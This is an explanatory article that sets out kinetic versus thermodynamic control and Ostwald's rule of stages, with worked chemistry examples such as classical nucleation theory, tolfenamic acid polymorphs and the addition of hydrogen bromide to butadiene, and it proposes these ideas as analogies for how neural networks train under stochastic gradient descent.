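# Kinetic versus thermodynamic control and Ostwald's rule of stages as models for neural network learning

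## Free energy, barriers and gradient training: the concepts needed

When a chemical reaction can yield several products, the one that forms fastest dominates under kinetic control. Under thermodynamic control, the products have had time to turn into one another, and the most stable one dominates. Ostwald's rule of stages, from 1897, holds that a less stable form tends to appear first and later give way to more stable ones. Researchers have borrowed both ideas to describe how neural networks learn, because training also passes through intermediate states and often ends at a solution that is not the best available.

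Training sometimes ends in one solution although another is better by some standard. The distinction between kinetic and thermodynamic control is borrowed from chemistry to ask whether the better solution was less favoured or only slower to reach. Longer training or a noisier procedure may find a solution that is only slow to reach, but if the process disfavours it, extra time will not help, and someone has to change the data, the model or the objective. The standard for "better" also has to be stated, because possible standards, such as lower error on the training data, lower error on unseen data, or higher probability in a Bayesian calculation, can disagree.

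In *The Kinetics of Training*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, the independent researcher Dong (2026) argues that theorists have mostly studied which states of a network an equilibrium theory would prefer, and have said much less about when a network reaches them. Dong writes that "a free energy is not a rate". This section explains that remark, starting with free energy.

### Energy, entropy and free energy

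Suppose a system can be in state A or state B. State A has energy 0 and contains one configuration, meaning one exact arrangement of the system's parts. State B has energy 2 and contains 20 configurations. If only energy mattered, the system would be more likely to be in state A.

A system in long contact with surroundings at temperature T occupies each configuration with a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the configuration's energy. This is the Boltzmann distribution, also called the Gibbs distribution. (Physicists usually write kT instead of T, where k is Boltzmann's constant; the units here make k equal to 1.) At T = 1, each configuration of B has a weight of exp(−2), about 0.135, while the single configuration of A has a weight of 1. But B has 20 configurations, with a combined weight of about 2.7, so the system spends about 73% of its time in B even though B has the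 higher energy.

Free energy packs this competition into one number. The entropy S of a state is the logarithm of its number of configurations, and the free energy is

F = E − TS.

State A has free energy F = 0, and state B has F = 2 − T ln 20. At equilibrium, the state with the lowest free energy has the largest share. At T = 1, that is B, with F ≈ −1.0. When the system cools to T = 0.5, B's free energy rises to about +0.5 and its share drops to 27%. The two free energies are equal at T ≈ 0.67, so the state the system favours depends on the temperature.

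### Barriers and waiting times

Nothing so far involves time. For that, chemists use the Arrhenius law, which gives the rate k of a reaction (a different k from Boltzmann's) as

k = A exp(−barrier/T),

where the prefactor A is roughly the frequency of attempts. IUPAC's *Arrhenius equation* (2014), an entry in the terminology compendium of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, notes that the original form treats both the prefactor and the barrier as independent of temperature. The barrier, or activation energy, is in the first place something chemists read off from data: IUPAC's *activation energy* defines it as an empirical parameter, obtained from how steeply the rate changes with temperature. The exponential makes rates very sensitive to it. At room temperature, an extra 5.7 kilojoules per mole of barrier slows a reaction tenfold.

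If a pass of free energy 10 separates A and B, with T = 1 and equal prefactors, the rate from A to B is proportional to exp(−10) and the rate back to exp(−11), because B lies about one unit lower. Their ratio is 2.7, the same as the ratio of the Boltzmann shares. Raising the pass to 20 cuts both rates by a factor of about 22,000 but leaves the eventual split at 73 to 27. The height of the pass therefore affects how long the system takes to settle but not the final split, which depends on the difference in free energy between A and B. Someone who started the system in A and looked too early would still find it there, and might wrongly conclude that A was the favoured state.

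### Metastable states, minima and saddles

A state is stable when no other state available to the system has a lower free energy. It is metastable when it withstands small disturbances although a state of lower free energy exists, and unstable when the slightest disturbance moves the system out of it. Diamond is metastable at ordinary pressure, since graphite is more stable and only a high barrier keeps the carbon atoms from rearranging. Very pure water can stay liquid below 0 °C until a first small crystal forms (nucleation) and grows.

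We can picture energy as height over a map of configurations. The slope is zero at both local minima and saddles. At a local minimum the ground rises in every direction, so the system can leave only if something pushes it uphill. At a saddle the ground falls in at least one direction, as at a mountain pass. The usual way to tell them apart is to check the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the energy. A point with zero slope is a minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle if some are positive and some negative.

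A saddle and a minimum behind a barrier can both delay a system, for different reasons. If a point moves downhill on the surface (x² − y²)/2 at a speed equal to the slope, its distance from the saddle along y grows as exp(t). A point that starts one thousandth of a unit off the ridge therefore takes about 6.9 units of time to get one unit away, and one that starts one millionth off takes 13.8. Neither needs noise to leave. A minimum behind a barrier of 10 at T = 1 holds the system for roughly exp(10), or 22,000, attempts, and without noise the system never leaves. On a plot of height against time, both delays can look like a flat stretch followed by a drop.

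### Gradient training

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights, written collectively as θ. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network does on its M training examples and is usually an average of one term per example. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent takes small steps in the opposite direction, scaled by the learning rate η.

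Computing the gradient over all M examples at every step is expensive. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws a random mini-batch B of m examples and uses the gradient of their average loss:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L_B(θ(t)).

In *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* (2023), Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues write each stochastic gradient descent update as a step along the full gradient plus a random term that averages zero. The network's weights then follow a biased diffusion over the loss surface, moving downhill more often than uphill.

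A network with one weight θ and two training examples shows where the randomness in SGD comes from. Suppose the examples have losses of (θ − 1)²/2 and (θ + 1)²/2. The average loss has its minimum at θ = 0, and full gradient descent converges there. SGD with one example per step keeps jittering around 0, because each step moves the weight towards +1 or −1, depending on the example drawn. The variance of the weight is η/(2 − η), which is 0.053 at a learning rate η of 0.1 and 0.11 at 0.2. Doubling the learning rate therefore roughly doubles the variance, just as doubling the temperature doubles the variance of a particle on a spring. This similarity is the reason for the term "effective temperature", which many papers take as proportional to learning rate over batch size.

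Researchers don't yet know whether the loss surfaces of real networks contain minima that could trap SGD. Early work used an analogy with spin glasses, a class of disordered magnets, to suggest that in high dimensions saddles dominate and poor local minima are exponentially rare. But Huang and Deng (2026) caution in their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, that nobody has verified the analogy's assumptions for practical architectures. Mathematicians have proved that no poor local minima exist in some tractable cases, notably deep linear networks with a squared loss. However, sufficiently deep linear networks also have degenerate saddles, where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, and these can be hard for gradient methods to escape.

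Barriers between solutions are also hard to pin down. The loss often climbs steeply along the straight line between the weights of two trained networks, but researchers have found curved paths between the same two points along which it stays low. Huang and Deng also describe experiments that first reorder one network's interchangeable hidden neurons to match the other's, after which even the straight line shows almost no barrier. The true barrier is the peak loss on the path where that peak is lowest, so the height along the straight line is only an upper bound. These findings concern pairs of solutions that ordinary training reached, and whether a barrier separates solutions of different kinds remains open. A low-loss path also does not guarantee a quick transition. If the path is narrow and few random steps find it, the barrier is entropic and appears in the free energy even though the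 loss never rises.

### Prior and posterior

Bayesian statistics supplies a standard of "better" that makes no reference to training. A prior p(θ) is a probability distribution over weights before any data arrive. The posterior is the distribution after the data, and it is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the data. If the loss is the average negative log-probability per example, the posterior is proportional to p(θ) exp(−ML(θ)). That is a Boltzmann distribution at T = 1, with ML(θ) − ln p(θ) as the energy. A region's share of the posterior is the sum over all the weights in it, so a wide region of slightly higher loss can outweigh a narrow region of lower loss, in the same way that B outweighed A. (Researchers describe this kind of width with the local learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's complexity that is lower when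 more nearby weights have almost the same loss.)

Under special conditions, training does sample from a posterior. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course text on Gaussian processes and feature learning, derives this result for Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with deliberately added random noise. Here, weight decay, a term that pulls the weights towards zero, controls the width of the prior, and the added noise acts as regularisation, limiting how closely the network fits the data. The posterior describes an ensemble of trained networks, whereas a training run normally produces only one. It gives the probability of each region, but not the number of training steps needed to reach it.

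### Stationary without being at equilibrium

When a random process runs for long enough, the probabilities of its states may settle into a stationary distribution, which no longer changes. Detailed balance is a stricter condition that requires every transition in the stationary distribution to occur as often as its reverse. The state chemists call equilibrium satisfies detailed balance.

A distribution can be stationary without being at equilibrium, as a walker on a ring of three states shows. The walker steps clockwise with probability 2/3 and anticlockwise with probability 1/3. By symmetry, it spends a third of its time in each state, and this distribution is stationary. But out of every nine steps, on average two lead from the first state to the second and only one leads back, so there is a constant net clockwise flow. Someone who knew only the occupancies would assign the three states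 equal energies and wrongly predict equal traffic in both directions.

The same distinction holds for weights that move through a continuous space. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how their probability density P changes:

∂P/∂t = −∇·J,

where J is the probability current. In a stationary state as much probability flows into each region as out of it, so ∇·J = 0. At equilibrium there is no flow anywhere, and J itself is zero. The standard equilibrium case in *Lecture notes* is a particle in a potential V with two wells, under noise of constant strength D. Its stationary density is proportional to exp(−V/D), which is the Boltzmann form with D as the temperature.

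For physical systems such as a protein folding in solution, Adhikari and colleagues attribute equilibrium to the Einstein relation, a fixed proportion between how readily the system moves in response to a force and how strongly it diffuses. SGD isn't guaranteed to satisfy this relation, because the learning rate sets the response to the gradient equally for every weight, while the noise depends on how gradients differ between training examples, which varies with direction and position. When detailed balance fails, a single energy function need not give both the final shares of states A and B and the ratio of the rates.

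### Proposed counterparts

*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) gives the usual analogy. If the noise of SGD is additive, the weights settle into a Gibbs distribution, with the loss as the energy and the noise as the temperature. Huang and Deng list more correspondences between physics and learning, but they warn that the loss is not strictly a physical energy, since it depends on the data and typically shifts when the training protocol changes.

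Temperature also has no single agreed definition. Besides the ratio of learning rate to batch size, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) lists a definition based on the mean kinetic energy of individual parameters, calculated separately for each layer, and another in which temperature rises non-linearly with the learning rate. The pairs below are hypotheses, each given with the condition it would have to meet.

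| In chemistry | Proposed counterpart in training | What the pairing requires |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Loss | One fixed function of the weights that, together with the noise, determines where they end up |
| Temperature | Gradient noise | Noise of equal strength in every direction and at every point, or a known correction where it differs |
| Phase | Type of solution | Regions of weight space distinct enough for a network to stay in one for many steps before it moves to another |
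| Reaction time | Training steps | Enough steps for passage in both directions, if the final preference is to show |

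## Ostwald's rule of stages, from 1897 to its modern tests

Benzamide, a simple organic compound, can crystallise in more than one structure, or polymorph. When Justus von Liebig and Friedrich Wöhler let a boiling solution of benzamide in water cool slowly, they first got a white mass of silky needles, the less stable form. Small cavities later opened in the mass, with crystals of a different form inside them, and within a few days the new crystals had replaced the needles.

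In 1897, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald argued that a system leaving one state for a more stable one usually goes to the "nächstliegende" (nearest) state rather than the most stable. Meister (2021) quotes his statement of the rule in *Ostwald's step rule*. One of the cases he generalised from, according to Frenkel (2008) in *Multiphase transformation and Ostwald's rule of stages during crystallization*, was mercury iodide, which first crystallises in a yellow form and then turns into a stable red one. Ostwald meant the rule to cover melts, condensing vapours and even reactions within a single solution, although chemists worked out the case of competing reaction products separately and much later. He did not explain why the rule holds, and Frenkel calls the observation counter-intuitive because the thermodynamic driving force is largest for a direct change to the stable form.

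Ostwald already knew of experiments in which the stable form seemed to appear straight away. According to Frenkel, he replied that the intermediate had formed in those cases too, but had transformed at once. Ostwald admitted that this explanation was questionable, since nobody could check it with the techniques of the time. It also means that failing to find an intermediate cannot refute the rule. But he expected that chemists could often slow the transformation enough to see the intermediate.

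Researchers have since observed some of these stages with later instruments. Frenkel's commentary discusses a 2008 experiment in which Sung-Yoon Chung and colleagues watched amorphous lithium iron phosphate crystallise under a high-resolution electron microscope and saw several kinds of metastable nanocrystal form before the stable structure. Nineteenth-century methods would have shown only the stable structure. Hadjittofis, Vargas and Litster (2022), in *Exploring the role of crystal habit in the Ostwald rule of stages*, crystallised calcium carbonate from very concentrated solutions, with an ion product more than 2,500 times the equilibrium value for calcite. Two metastable forms, vaterite and aragonite, crystallised and dissolved before calcite emerged.

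But Ostwald's rule also has real exceptions. In *Limit of validity of Ostwald's rule of stages*, Hedges and Whitelam (2011) list amino acids that crystallise without a metastable polymorph, and simulated carbon dioxide that freezes directly. They call the rule a rule of thumb without a theoretical foundation.

### Two meanings of "nearest"

Most chemists have taken "nearest" to mean nearest in free energy. The parent phase (the solution, melt or vapour that is about to crystallise) has the highest free energy, so the crystal form nearest to it is the least stable. Threlfall (2003), in *Structural and Thermodynamic Explanations of Ostwald's Rule*, states the rule this way, with the least stable polymorph forming first.

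In 1933, Stranski and Totomanow proposed instead that the first phase to appear is the one behind the smallest free-energy barrier. Their criterion often gives the same phase as Ostwald's, but not always. Suppose the parent phase has a free energy of 10, a metastable crystal has 6 and the stable crystal has 0. Under Ostwald's criterion, the metastable crystal appears first, whatever the barriers are. But if the barrier to the metastable crystal is 8 and the barrier to the stable one is 5, the stable crystal appears first under Stranski and Totomanow's criterion.

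Meister thinks that chemists have mistranslated Ostwald, and that "nearest" should mean "behind the lowest kinetic barrier". The rule would then be equivalent to the Arrhenius law and would always hold, but it would mean little more than that the fastest process finishes first. Chemists could no longer predict the first crystal from free energies alone and would have to find out which barrier is lowest. Anyone who applies the rule to neural networks also has to choose whether "nearest" means closest in loss to where training began or quickest to learn.

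### The classical nucleation barrier

Classical nucleation theory gives one way to calculate the barrier. It treats the first region of a new phase as a small sphere of radius r with the same properties as a large crystal. Each unit of volume inside the sphere lowers the free energy by Δg. Each unit of surface raises it by γ, because molecules at the boundary fit badly with their surroundings. The total change is

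ΔG(r) = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³Δg.

For a small sphere the surface term is larger, so the free energy rises as the sphere grows. For a large one the volume term wins. The turning point is where the derivative is zero:

8πrγ − 4πr²Δg = 0, which gives r* = 2γ/Δg.

A nucleus smaller than r* tends to dissolve and a larger one tends to grow. Putting r* back into ΔG(r) gives the height of the barrier:

ΔG* = 16πγ³/(3Δg²).

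A metastable form always has a smaller Δg than the stable form, which on its own would give it a higher barrier. It can nucleate first only if its surface is cheap enough to make up for this. Writing m for the metastable form and s for the stable one, its barrier is lower when γm³/Δgm² < γs³/Δgs², or

γm/γs < (Δgm/Δgs)^(2/3).

Suppose the metastable form gains only 0.7 times as much free energy per volume as the stable form. The threshold is then 0.7^(2/3), or about 0.79. If the metastable form's surface energy is 0.6 times that of the stable form, its nucleation barrier is 0.6³/0.7² = 0.44 times as high. If the stable form's barrier is 40 kT (with Boltzmann's constant k now written out), the metastable form's is about 17.6 kT, and with equal prefactors it nucleates about five billion times faster. But if its surface energy is 0.9 times that of the stable form, its barrier is about 59.5 kT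 and the stable form nucleates far faster. The bulk free energies are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on them cannot predict which form appears first.

Concentration also affects which form nucleates first. For a crystal that grows from solution, Δg is proportional to the logarithm of the concentration divided by that form's solubility. Metastable forms are more soluble, so they always have the smaller Δg, but the ratio Δgm/Δgs approaches 1 as the solution becomes more concentrated. High concentrations therefore favour the metastable form. Hodnett and Verma (2019), in *Thermodynamic vs. Kinetic Basis for Polymorph Selection*, calculated where the order switches. A metastable form with 0.8 times the surface energy and 1.5 times the solubility of the stable form nucleates first only if the concentration exceeds about four times the stable form's solubility. At the same surface-energy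 ratio, this threshold is about twice the stable form's solubility for a solubility ratio of 1.2, and about eight times for a ratio of 1.8.

Classical theory can explain Ostwald's observations if metastable forms tend to have low surface energies. There is some evidence that they do. Meister cites a 1982 survey by Söhnel, which found that more soluble salts generally have lower surface tension against water, with exceptions. A possible reason is that the structure of a metastable phase is more like that of the surrounding solution. Frenkel finds the argument unsatisfying because, in his view, it still leaves unexplained why metastable phases have low surface energies.

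He suggests that for complicated materials the answer may be fairly trivial. Most substances have many possible polymorphs, and only one is the most stable. Suppose a compound has ten metastable forms, each with an independent 20% chance of having a lower barrier than the stable form. The chance that at least one has a lower barrier is then 89%. These figures are invented, and real polymorphs are not independent of one another. On this account, a metastable form usually comes first because there are so many candidates, and no special link between stability and speed is needed.

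Frenkel mentions an older conjecture by Alexander and McTague that random fluctuations in simple melts favour arranging atoms in a body-centred cubic lattice. This could explain why a metastable crystal with that lattice appears first. But the liquid would favour the same lattice just as much if it were the stable one, so the conjecture also counts against Ostwald's rule.

One weakness of classical theory is its assumption that a tiny nucleus has the same structure as a large crystal. *Homogeneous nucleation and the Ostwald step rule* (ten Wolde and Frenkel, 1999) describes simulations of several systems in which nuclei below the critical size can have a qualitatively different structure from larger ones. Traces of the early structure survive in the outer layer of the larger nuclei. A stage can therefore take place inside a single nucleus, without a metastable crystal growing large enough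 to see.

### A model in which both criteria fail

Hedges and Whitelam built a model simple enough that they could compare the barriers with what happens. A square grid of 100 by 100 sites represents a surface. Each site is empty or holds one particle, which points in one of 24 directions. Two neighbouring particles lower the energy by J however they point. They lower it by a further Q if they are aligned, and raise it by Q if they point in opposite directions. Particles can land on the surface, leave it or rotate in place.

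The particles can form a sparse vapour, a dense but disordered liquid, or an aligned crystal. Hedges and Whitelam focused on two settings of J and Q, which they called B and C. In both, the vapour has the highest free energy, the liquid comes next and the crystal has the lowest. By Ostwald's criterion, a surface that starts with vapour should therefore show liquid before crystal at both settings.

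They then calculated the free energy of a growing cluster from its size and the number of aligned particles in it. At B, the easiest route goes through a liquid-like nucleus, and the direct route through a crystalline nucleus is about 15 kT higher in free energy. At C, where alignment matters more, the direct route is lower by about 5 kT. The preferred route changes between B and C even though the order of the three phases stays the same.

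Finally they ran the dynamics with fast and with slow rotation.

| Setting | Rotation | What formed from the vapour | Ostwald's criterion | Stranski and Totomanow's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Fast | A small liquid droplet that soon crystallised | Holds, but only at microscopic scale | Holds |
| B | Slow | Liquid, which filled the surface and did not crystallise during the run | Holds | Holds |
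| C | Fast | Crystal, with no liquid seen | Fails | Holds |
| C | Slow | Liquid, which filled the surface | Holds | Fails |

In the slow runs at C, the system took the route with the higher barrier although a lower one was available. A likely reason is that a particle that lands at the wrong angle can't turn before its neighbours arrive, so the cluster grows disordered. In Arrhenius terms, slow rotation lowers the prefactor of the crystalline route. Between the fast and slow runs, the ratio of attempted rotations to attempted landings and departures changed by a factor of nearly 10,000. This could plausibly outweigh the 5 kT difference at C, which corresponds to a factor of about 150 in rate. The 15 kT difference at B corresponds to a factor of about three million, and there the system took the lower-barrier route even under fast rotation.

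Hedges and Whitelam chose moves that satisfy detailed balance at every rotation rate, so changing the rate affects which phase comes first but leaves the equilibrium shares of the phases unchanged. SGD does not guarantee this, so changing how fast parts of a network learn could alter both which solution appears first and the long-run share of each.

This is an imperfect test of Ostwald's rule, which concerns metastable intermediates. Hedges and Whitelam concede that the liquid at B and C is at most weakly metastable, and their model is two-dimensional and represents no particular substance. They conclude that a liquid stage is likely when particles rotate slowly, when they must align very precisely, and when the aligning force is only just strong enough to make the crystal stable.

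### First to nucleate or first to be seen

Both criteria are about nucleation, but a chemist records the first crystal large enough to detect. Cardew, Cruz-Cabeza and colleagues (2026) show how much this difference can matter in *Nucleation and Growth Kinetics in a Polymorphic System*, a study of tolfenamic acid, an anti-inflammatory drug whose stable form is white and whose metastable form is yellow. In 19 sets of experiments, they cooled small vials of the drug dissolved in isopropanol, waited until crystals dimmed a beam of light, and noted the crystals' colour. They recorded 3,434 crystallisations.

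In all but one of the 19 sets, the first vial to crystallise contained the yellow form, as Ostwald would have predicted. Yet in 16 sets, most of the vials that crystallised gave the white form. These results would be hard to reconcile if the outcome depended only on nucleation, because the form that nucleated faster would appear in more vials and should also tend to appear early.

Cardew and colleagues explain the pattern by how fast the crystals grew. In their first set, they estimate that a white nucleus took about 19,500 seconds to form on average and a yellow one about 100,000 seconds. But white crystals then needed about 3,900 seconds to become detectable, while yellow ones needed only about 1,400. Any yellow nucleus that happened to form early was therefore visible long before a white one could be. They saw the metastable form first, even though the stable form nucleated faster in most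 sets.

The growth times are rough because the researchers took them from the earliest vial of each colour. When a vial held a mixture, they assumed that the yellow form had come first, although relaxing this assumption made little difference to the estimated nucleation rates. Oddly, the glassware also affected which form appeared first. In one set that included some old vials cleaned with acetone, 84% of the crystallisations were yellow, compared with 47% under the same conditions with new vials. In another set, where all the vials were reused, 156 out of 157 gave yellow crystals. The team doesn't know what the cleaning changed, but it didn't alter the stability of either form.

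### Stages without a nucleation barrier

The classical argument relies on a barrier that comes from the free energy needed to create a surface. In *Ostwald's Rule of Stages in one-dimension*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked whether the rule holds without that barrier. They used a seven-amino-acid peptide that assembles into long rows on graphite. A row has two ends whatever its length, so making it longer adds no boundary. Above the solubility limit, every unit added to a stable starting unit lowers the free energy, so there is no critical size and no barrier ΔG*.

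The peptide forms two kinds of row that can be distinguished by height with an atomic force microscope, about 0.6 nanometres for the metastable phase and about 0.8 for the stable phase. At a peptide concentration of 4 micromolar, islands of the metastable phase appeared within 6 minutes, and the stable phase appeared in the observed region after about 31 minutes. It then spread while the metastable islands dissolved. At 5 micromolar the metastable phase covered the whole surface within about 10 minutes, but after about 19 hours only the stable phase was left.

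The 31-minute figure calls for caution. In another run, the team let a 4 micromolar solution flow into a cell of pure water and saw stable rows nucleate as early as two minutes after injection. The two runs are hard to compare because the concentration in that cell was below 4 micromolar. But the researchers also say they did not count the few early stable rows when they measured coverage. The metastable phase clearly formed much faster and dominated at first, but whether it nucleated first is less clear.

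Since there is no free-energy barrier, Chen and colleagues explain the order by kinetics alone. The rate at which new rows form is

J = K(c − cₑ),

where c is the peptide concentration, cₑ is the solubility of the phase, and K is a rate constant that depends exponentially on an activation energy, as in the Arrhenius law. The slowest step is the joining of two peptides into a pair on the surface. The stable phase has the lower solubility, so its factor (c − cₑ) is always larger. If it still forms more slowly, its K must be smaller.

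This account predicts that the metastable phase can form faster than the stable one only above a certain concentration. Suppose the metastable phase has a solubility of 1 and the stable phase 0.5, in arbitrary units, and K is three times larger for the metastable phase. Metastable rows then form about 2.6 times as fast as stable ones at a concentration of 4, but half as fast at 1.1. The rates are equal at 1.25, and below 1 the metastable phase cannot form. In the experiment, only the stable phase appeared at 1 micromolar and the metastable phase led at 4, so the real crossover lies between those concentrations. Classical nucleation theory also predicts that high concentrations favour the metastable form, so the direction of this effect alone can't distinguish the two accounts.

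The reason K should be smaller for the stable phase is more speculative. The peptide is coiled in solution and has to stretch out on the graphite. Its unit is 4.4 nanometres long in the stable phase and 3.9 in the metastable one, so forming the stable phase probably means breaking more bonds within the peptide and pushing more water off the surface. Chen and colleagues inferred the higher activation energy from the order in which the phases appeared, without measuring it independently, and the inference depends on the prefactors being similar. They expect that more stable one-dimensional phases will usually have higher activation energies.

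### Replacement by dissolution and regrowth

In the peptide experiment, stable rows formed only on bare graphite, from peptides in the solution. Chen and colleagues never saw a metastable row rearrange into a stable one, which is what the word "stages" suggests, or a stable row form on top of a metastable island.

As the stable rows grew, they took peptides out of the solution. Once the concentration fell below the solubility of the metastable phase, the metastable islands began to dissolve, which released more peptides for the stable rows. Chemists call this process dissolution and reprecipitation, and it is also common in three-dimensional crystals.

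At 5 micromolar, the stable rows at first had no bare graphite to start on. But peptides kept attaching to and detaching from the ends of the metastable rows, so small gaps opened and closed along the borders between islands and at defects inside them. Stable rows began in these gaps. They had no room to turn, and many lined up with the surrounding metastable islands, in a direction that stable rows otherwise avoid. After 19 hours the metastable phase had gone, but its directions were still visible in the pattern of the stable phase. Two surfaces could therefore both end in the stable phase and still differ because of the stages they had passed through.

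An intermediate phase can also help the next phase form. Stoica, Verwer and colleagues (2006), in *Epitaxial 2D nucleation of the stable polymorphic form of the steroid 7αMNa*, watched the stable form of a steroid nucleate on one face of the metastable crystals in a solution of low supersaturation. They found that the stable form needed the metastable crystals to nucleate and grow. Removing the intermediate would have delayed the steroid's stable form, whereas the peptide's intermediate hindered the stable form.

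### Seeding and disappearing polymorphs

A seed is a small crystal of the desired form that gets into the solution on purpose or by accident. If its radius is larger than the critical radius r*, it grows at once and the nucleation barrier no longer matters. Cardew and colleagues saw this with tolfenamic acid. The yellow metastable form stayed unchanged in isopropanol for months, with or without stirring. When they added seeds of the white form and stirred, the conversion took hours.

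Accidental seeds can stop laboratories from making a crystal form they used to make, which is a well-known problem in the drug industry. Chemists call the lost form a disappearing polymorph. The HIV drug ritonavir went on sale in 1996, in capsules based on the only crystal form then known. In 1998 a second form appeared. It was more stable and much less soluble, so the capsules no longer worked properly, and the manufacturer, Abbott, had to withdraw them until it had a new formulation. Laboratories exposed to the new form found that they could no longer make the old one. Seeds of around 10⁻¹⁵ grams, a few million molecules, are probably enough to make a form disappear in this way.

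The nucleation barrier explains why a stable form can remain undiscovered for a long time. In the example with barriers of 17.6 and 40 kT, only about one nucleus in five billion would be of the stable form. A chemist with a few flasks would never see it, but a factory that runs large vessels for years might. Once the stable form has crystallised, its seeds can spread on equipment, clothing and dust. Crystallisation then starts from a solution that already contains seeds, although the old form is as stable as it was before. In principle, chemists can still make the old form in a laboratory that no seed has reached.

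Seeding works when nucleation is the slow step, but nucleation is not always the slow step. In a later conference abstract, *Ostwald's step rule*, Meister (2025) points out that quartz and dolomite, two of the most abundant minerals in sedimentary rock, do not precipitate directly from water while it is supersaturated with one of their metastable relatives. Even a much higher concentration does not make them precipitate, and seed crystals may not help. He concludes that the obstacle is growth rather than nucleation, although he had conceded in 2021 that the mechanism was not entirely clear. In his example from nature, a Pacific sediment core, the water was supersaturated with quartz, but quartz did not form while the water was still saturated with opal, a less stable form of silica. Quartz appeared only about 400 metres below the sea floor, where the water was no longer saturated with opal.

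## Kinetic and thermodynamic control of chemical reactions, from the 1940s

Ostwald's rule is about which form of a substance appears first. Organic chemists faced a similar question with reactions that can give two different compounds. In 1944, Robert Burns Woodward and Harold Baer re-examined a reaction that Otto Diels and Kurt Alder had reported in 1929, in which maleic anhydride joins onto a fulvene, a small ring compound. The two molecules can join in two orientations, called endo and exo. Woodward and Baer found that the endo product formed faster, but longer reaction times and higher temperatures raised the share of the exo product. The endo product easily broke down into the starting materials, which could then recombine, while the exo product was very stable.

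Catchpole, Hughes and Ingold described the same distinction independently in 1948. In their reaction, an acetate group replaced the chlorine atom in an organic chloride and could attach at either of two positions, giving two acetates, one of which then turned into the other. They did not claim the idea was wholly new, since chemists already knew it from reactions in which a hydrogen ion moves from one part of a molecule to another.

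### Hydrogen bromide and butadiene

The usual textbook example is the addition of hydrogen bromide to butadiene, a chain of four carbon atoms with a double bond at each end. Hydrogen attaches to the first carbon and bromine to either the second, giving the 1,2 adduct, or the fourth, giving the 1,4 adduct. According to OpenStax's *Kinetic versus Thermodynamic Control of Reactions*, the ratio of the 1,2 to the 1,4 adduct is 71 to 29 at 0 °C, but 15 to 85 at 40 °C.

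Both products come from the same intermediate, which forms when a hydrogen ion attaches to the molecule and has a positive charge shared mainly between the second and fourth carbons. Bromide usually attacks the second carbon faster, and the common explanation is that this carbon carries more of the charge. JoVE's *Electrophilic Addition of HX to 1,3-Butadiene* explains that the 1,4 adduct is more stable because its double bond has more carbon groups attached. When the mixture is warm, the 1,2 adduct can lose its bromide and return to the charged intermediate, where bromide can attack either carbon again.

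The two ratios alone don't prove this account, because heating might have made the 1,4 adduct form faster than the 1,2 adduct. But OpenStax also reports that when the 0 °C mixture is warmed to 40 °C with hydrogen bromide present, its ratio slowly changes from 71:29 to 15:85, so molecules that had already formed must have changed into one another. An even stronger test would be to start with the pure 1,4 adduct and check that it also reaches 15:85.

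If the cold ratio reflects only the rates and the warm ratio only the stabilities, the ratios imply that the barrier to the 1,2 adduct is about 2.0 kJ/mol lower than the barrier to the 1,4 adduct, and that the free energy of the 1,4 adduct is about 4.5 kJ/mol lower than that of the 1,2 adduct. These small differences are enough to reverse which product dominates.

A large share of the stable product does not prove thermodynamic control either. According to Lumen Learning's organic chemistry course, hydrogen bromide can also add to butadiene through a chain of reactions between free radicals (molecules with an unpaired electron), which gives almost entirely the 1,4 adduct. A chemist who found mostly that adduct would still have to check whether the products had interconverted.

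### The two-product model

Suppose a reactant A can turn into a kinetic product K, which forms quickly, or a stable product S, which forms slowly. Both steps can reverse:

A ⇌ K, with rate constants k₁ forward and k₋₁ back,

A ⇌ S, with rate constants k₂ forward and k₋₂ back.

At the start there is no K or S to turn back, so the amounts formed are proportional to the forward rates. To calculate these, chemists often use the Eyring equation of 1935:

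k = (k_B T/h) exp(−ΔG‡/RT).

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, h is Planck's constant, R is the gas constant, and ΔG‡ is the free energy of the barrier measured from the molecule's starting state. The equation resembles the Arrhenius law, but its prefactor is the same for every reaction at a given temperature, about 6.2 × 10¹² per second at 25 °C. Dividing one forward rate by the other cancels the prefactor and gives the early ratio:

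[K]/[S] = k₁/k₂ = exp((ΔG‡_S − ΔG‡_K)/RT).

At equilibrium, each step runs as often forwards as backwards, so k₁[A] = k₋₁[K] and k₂[A] = k₋₂[S]. Solving for the two products gives the late ratio:

[S]/[K] = (k₂/k₋₂)/(k₁/k₋₁) = exp((G_K − G_S)/RT).

At equilibrium, the ratio of the two products depends only on their free energies and not on the barriers, as in the first section's example of states A and B.

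Suppose the barriers from A are 80 kJ/mol to K and 85 kJ/mol to S, and that K and S lie 20 and 28 kJ/mol below A. At 25 °C, RT is 2.48 kJ/mol. The early ratio is exp(5/2.48), or about 7.5 to 1 in favour of K. Half of A has reacted after about 10 seconds and 98% after a minute. The late ratio is exp(8/2.48), or about 25 to 1 in favour of S.

The change from one ratio to the other is much slower. A molecule of K has to climb 100 kJ/mol to get back to A, which it does about once every 15 hours. Then it usually becomes K again, and it turns into S only about 12% of the time. Counting passages in both directions, the mixture approaches its final ratio with a time constant of

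τ = (k₁ + k₂)/(k₋₁k₂ + k₋₂k₁),

which is about five days. K and S draw level after about three days, and the ratio takes around a month to get close to 25 to 1.

### Time, temperature and reversibility

Heating the same mixture changes the time constant greatly and the two ratios modestly. The figures below are for free energies that don't change with temperature, which is a simplification.

| Temperature | Early ratio, K to S | Time constant for interconversion | Final ratio, S to K |
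|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 9 to 1 | About nine months | 34 to 1 |
| 25 °C | 7.5 to 1 | About five days | 25 to 1 |
| 100 °C | 5 to 1 | About 70 seconds | 13 to 1 |

After an hour, the product mixture contains about 7 parts of K to 1 of S at 25 °C, and 13 parts of S to 1 of K at 100 °C. The molecules and their energy levels are the same at both temperatures, so calling a reaction kinetically or thermodynamically controlled makes little sense without giving a time and a temperature.

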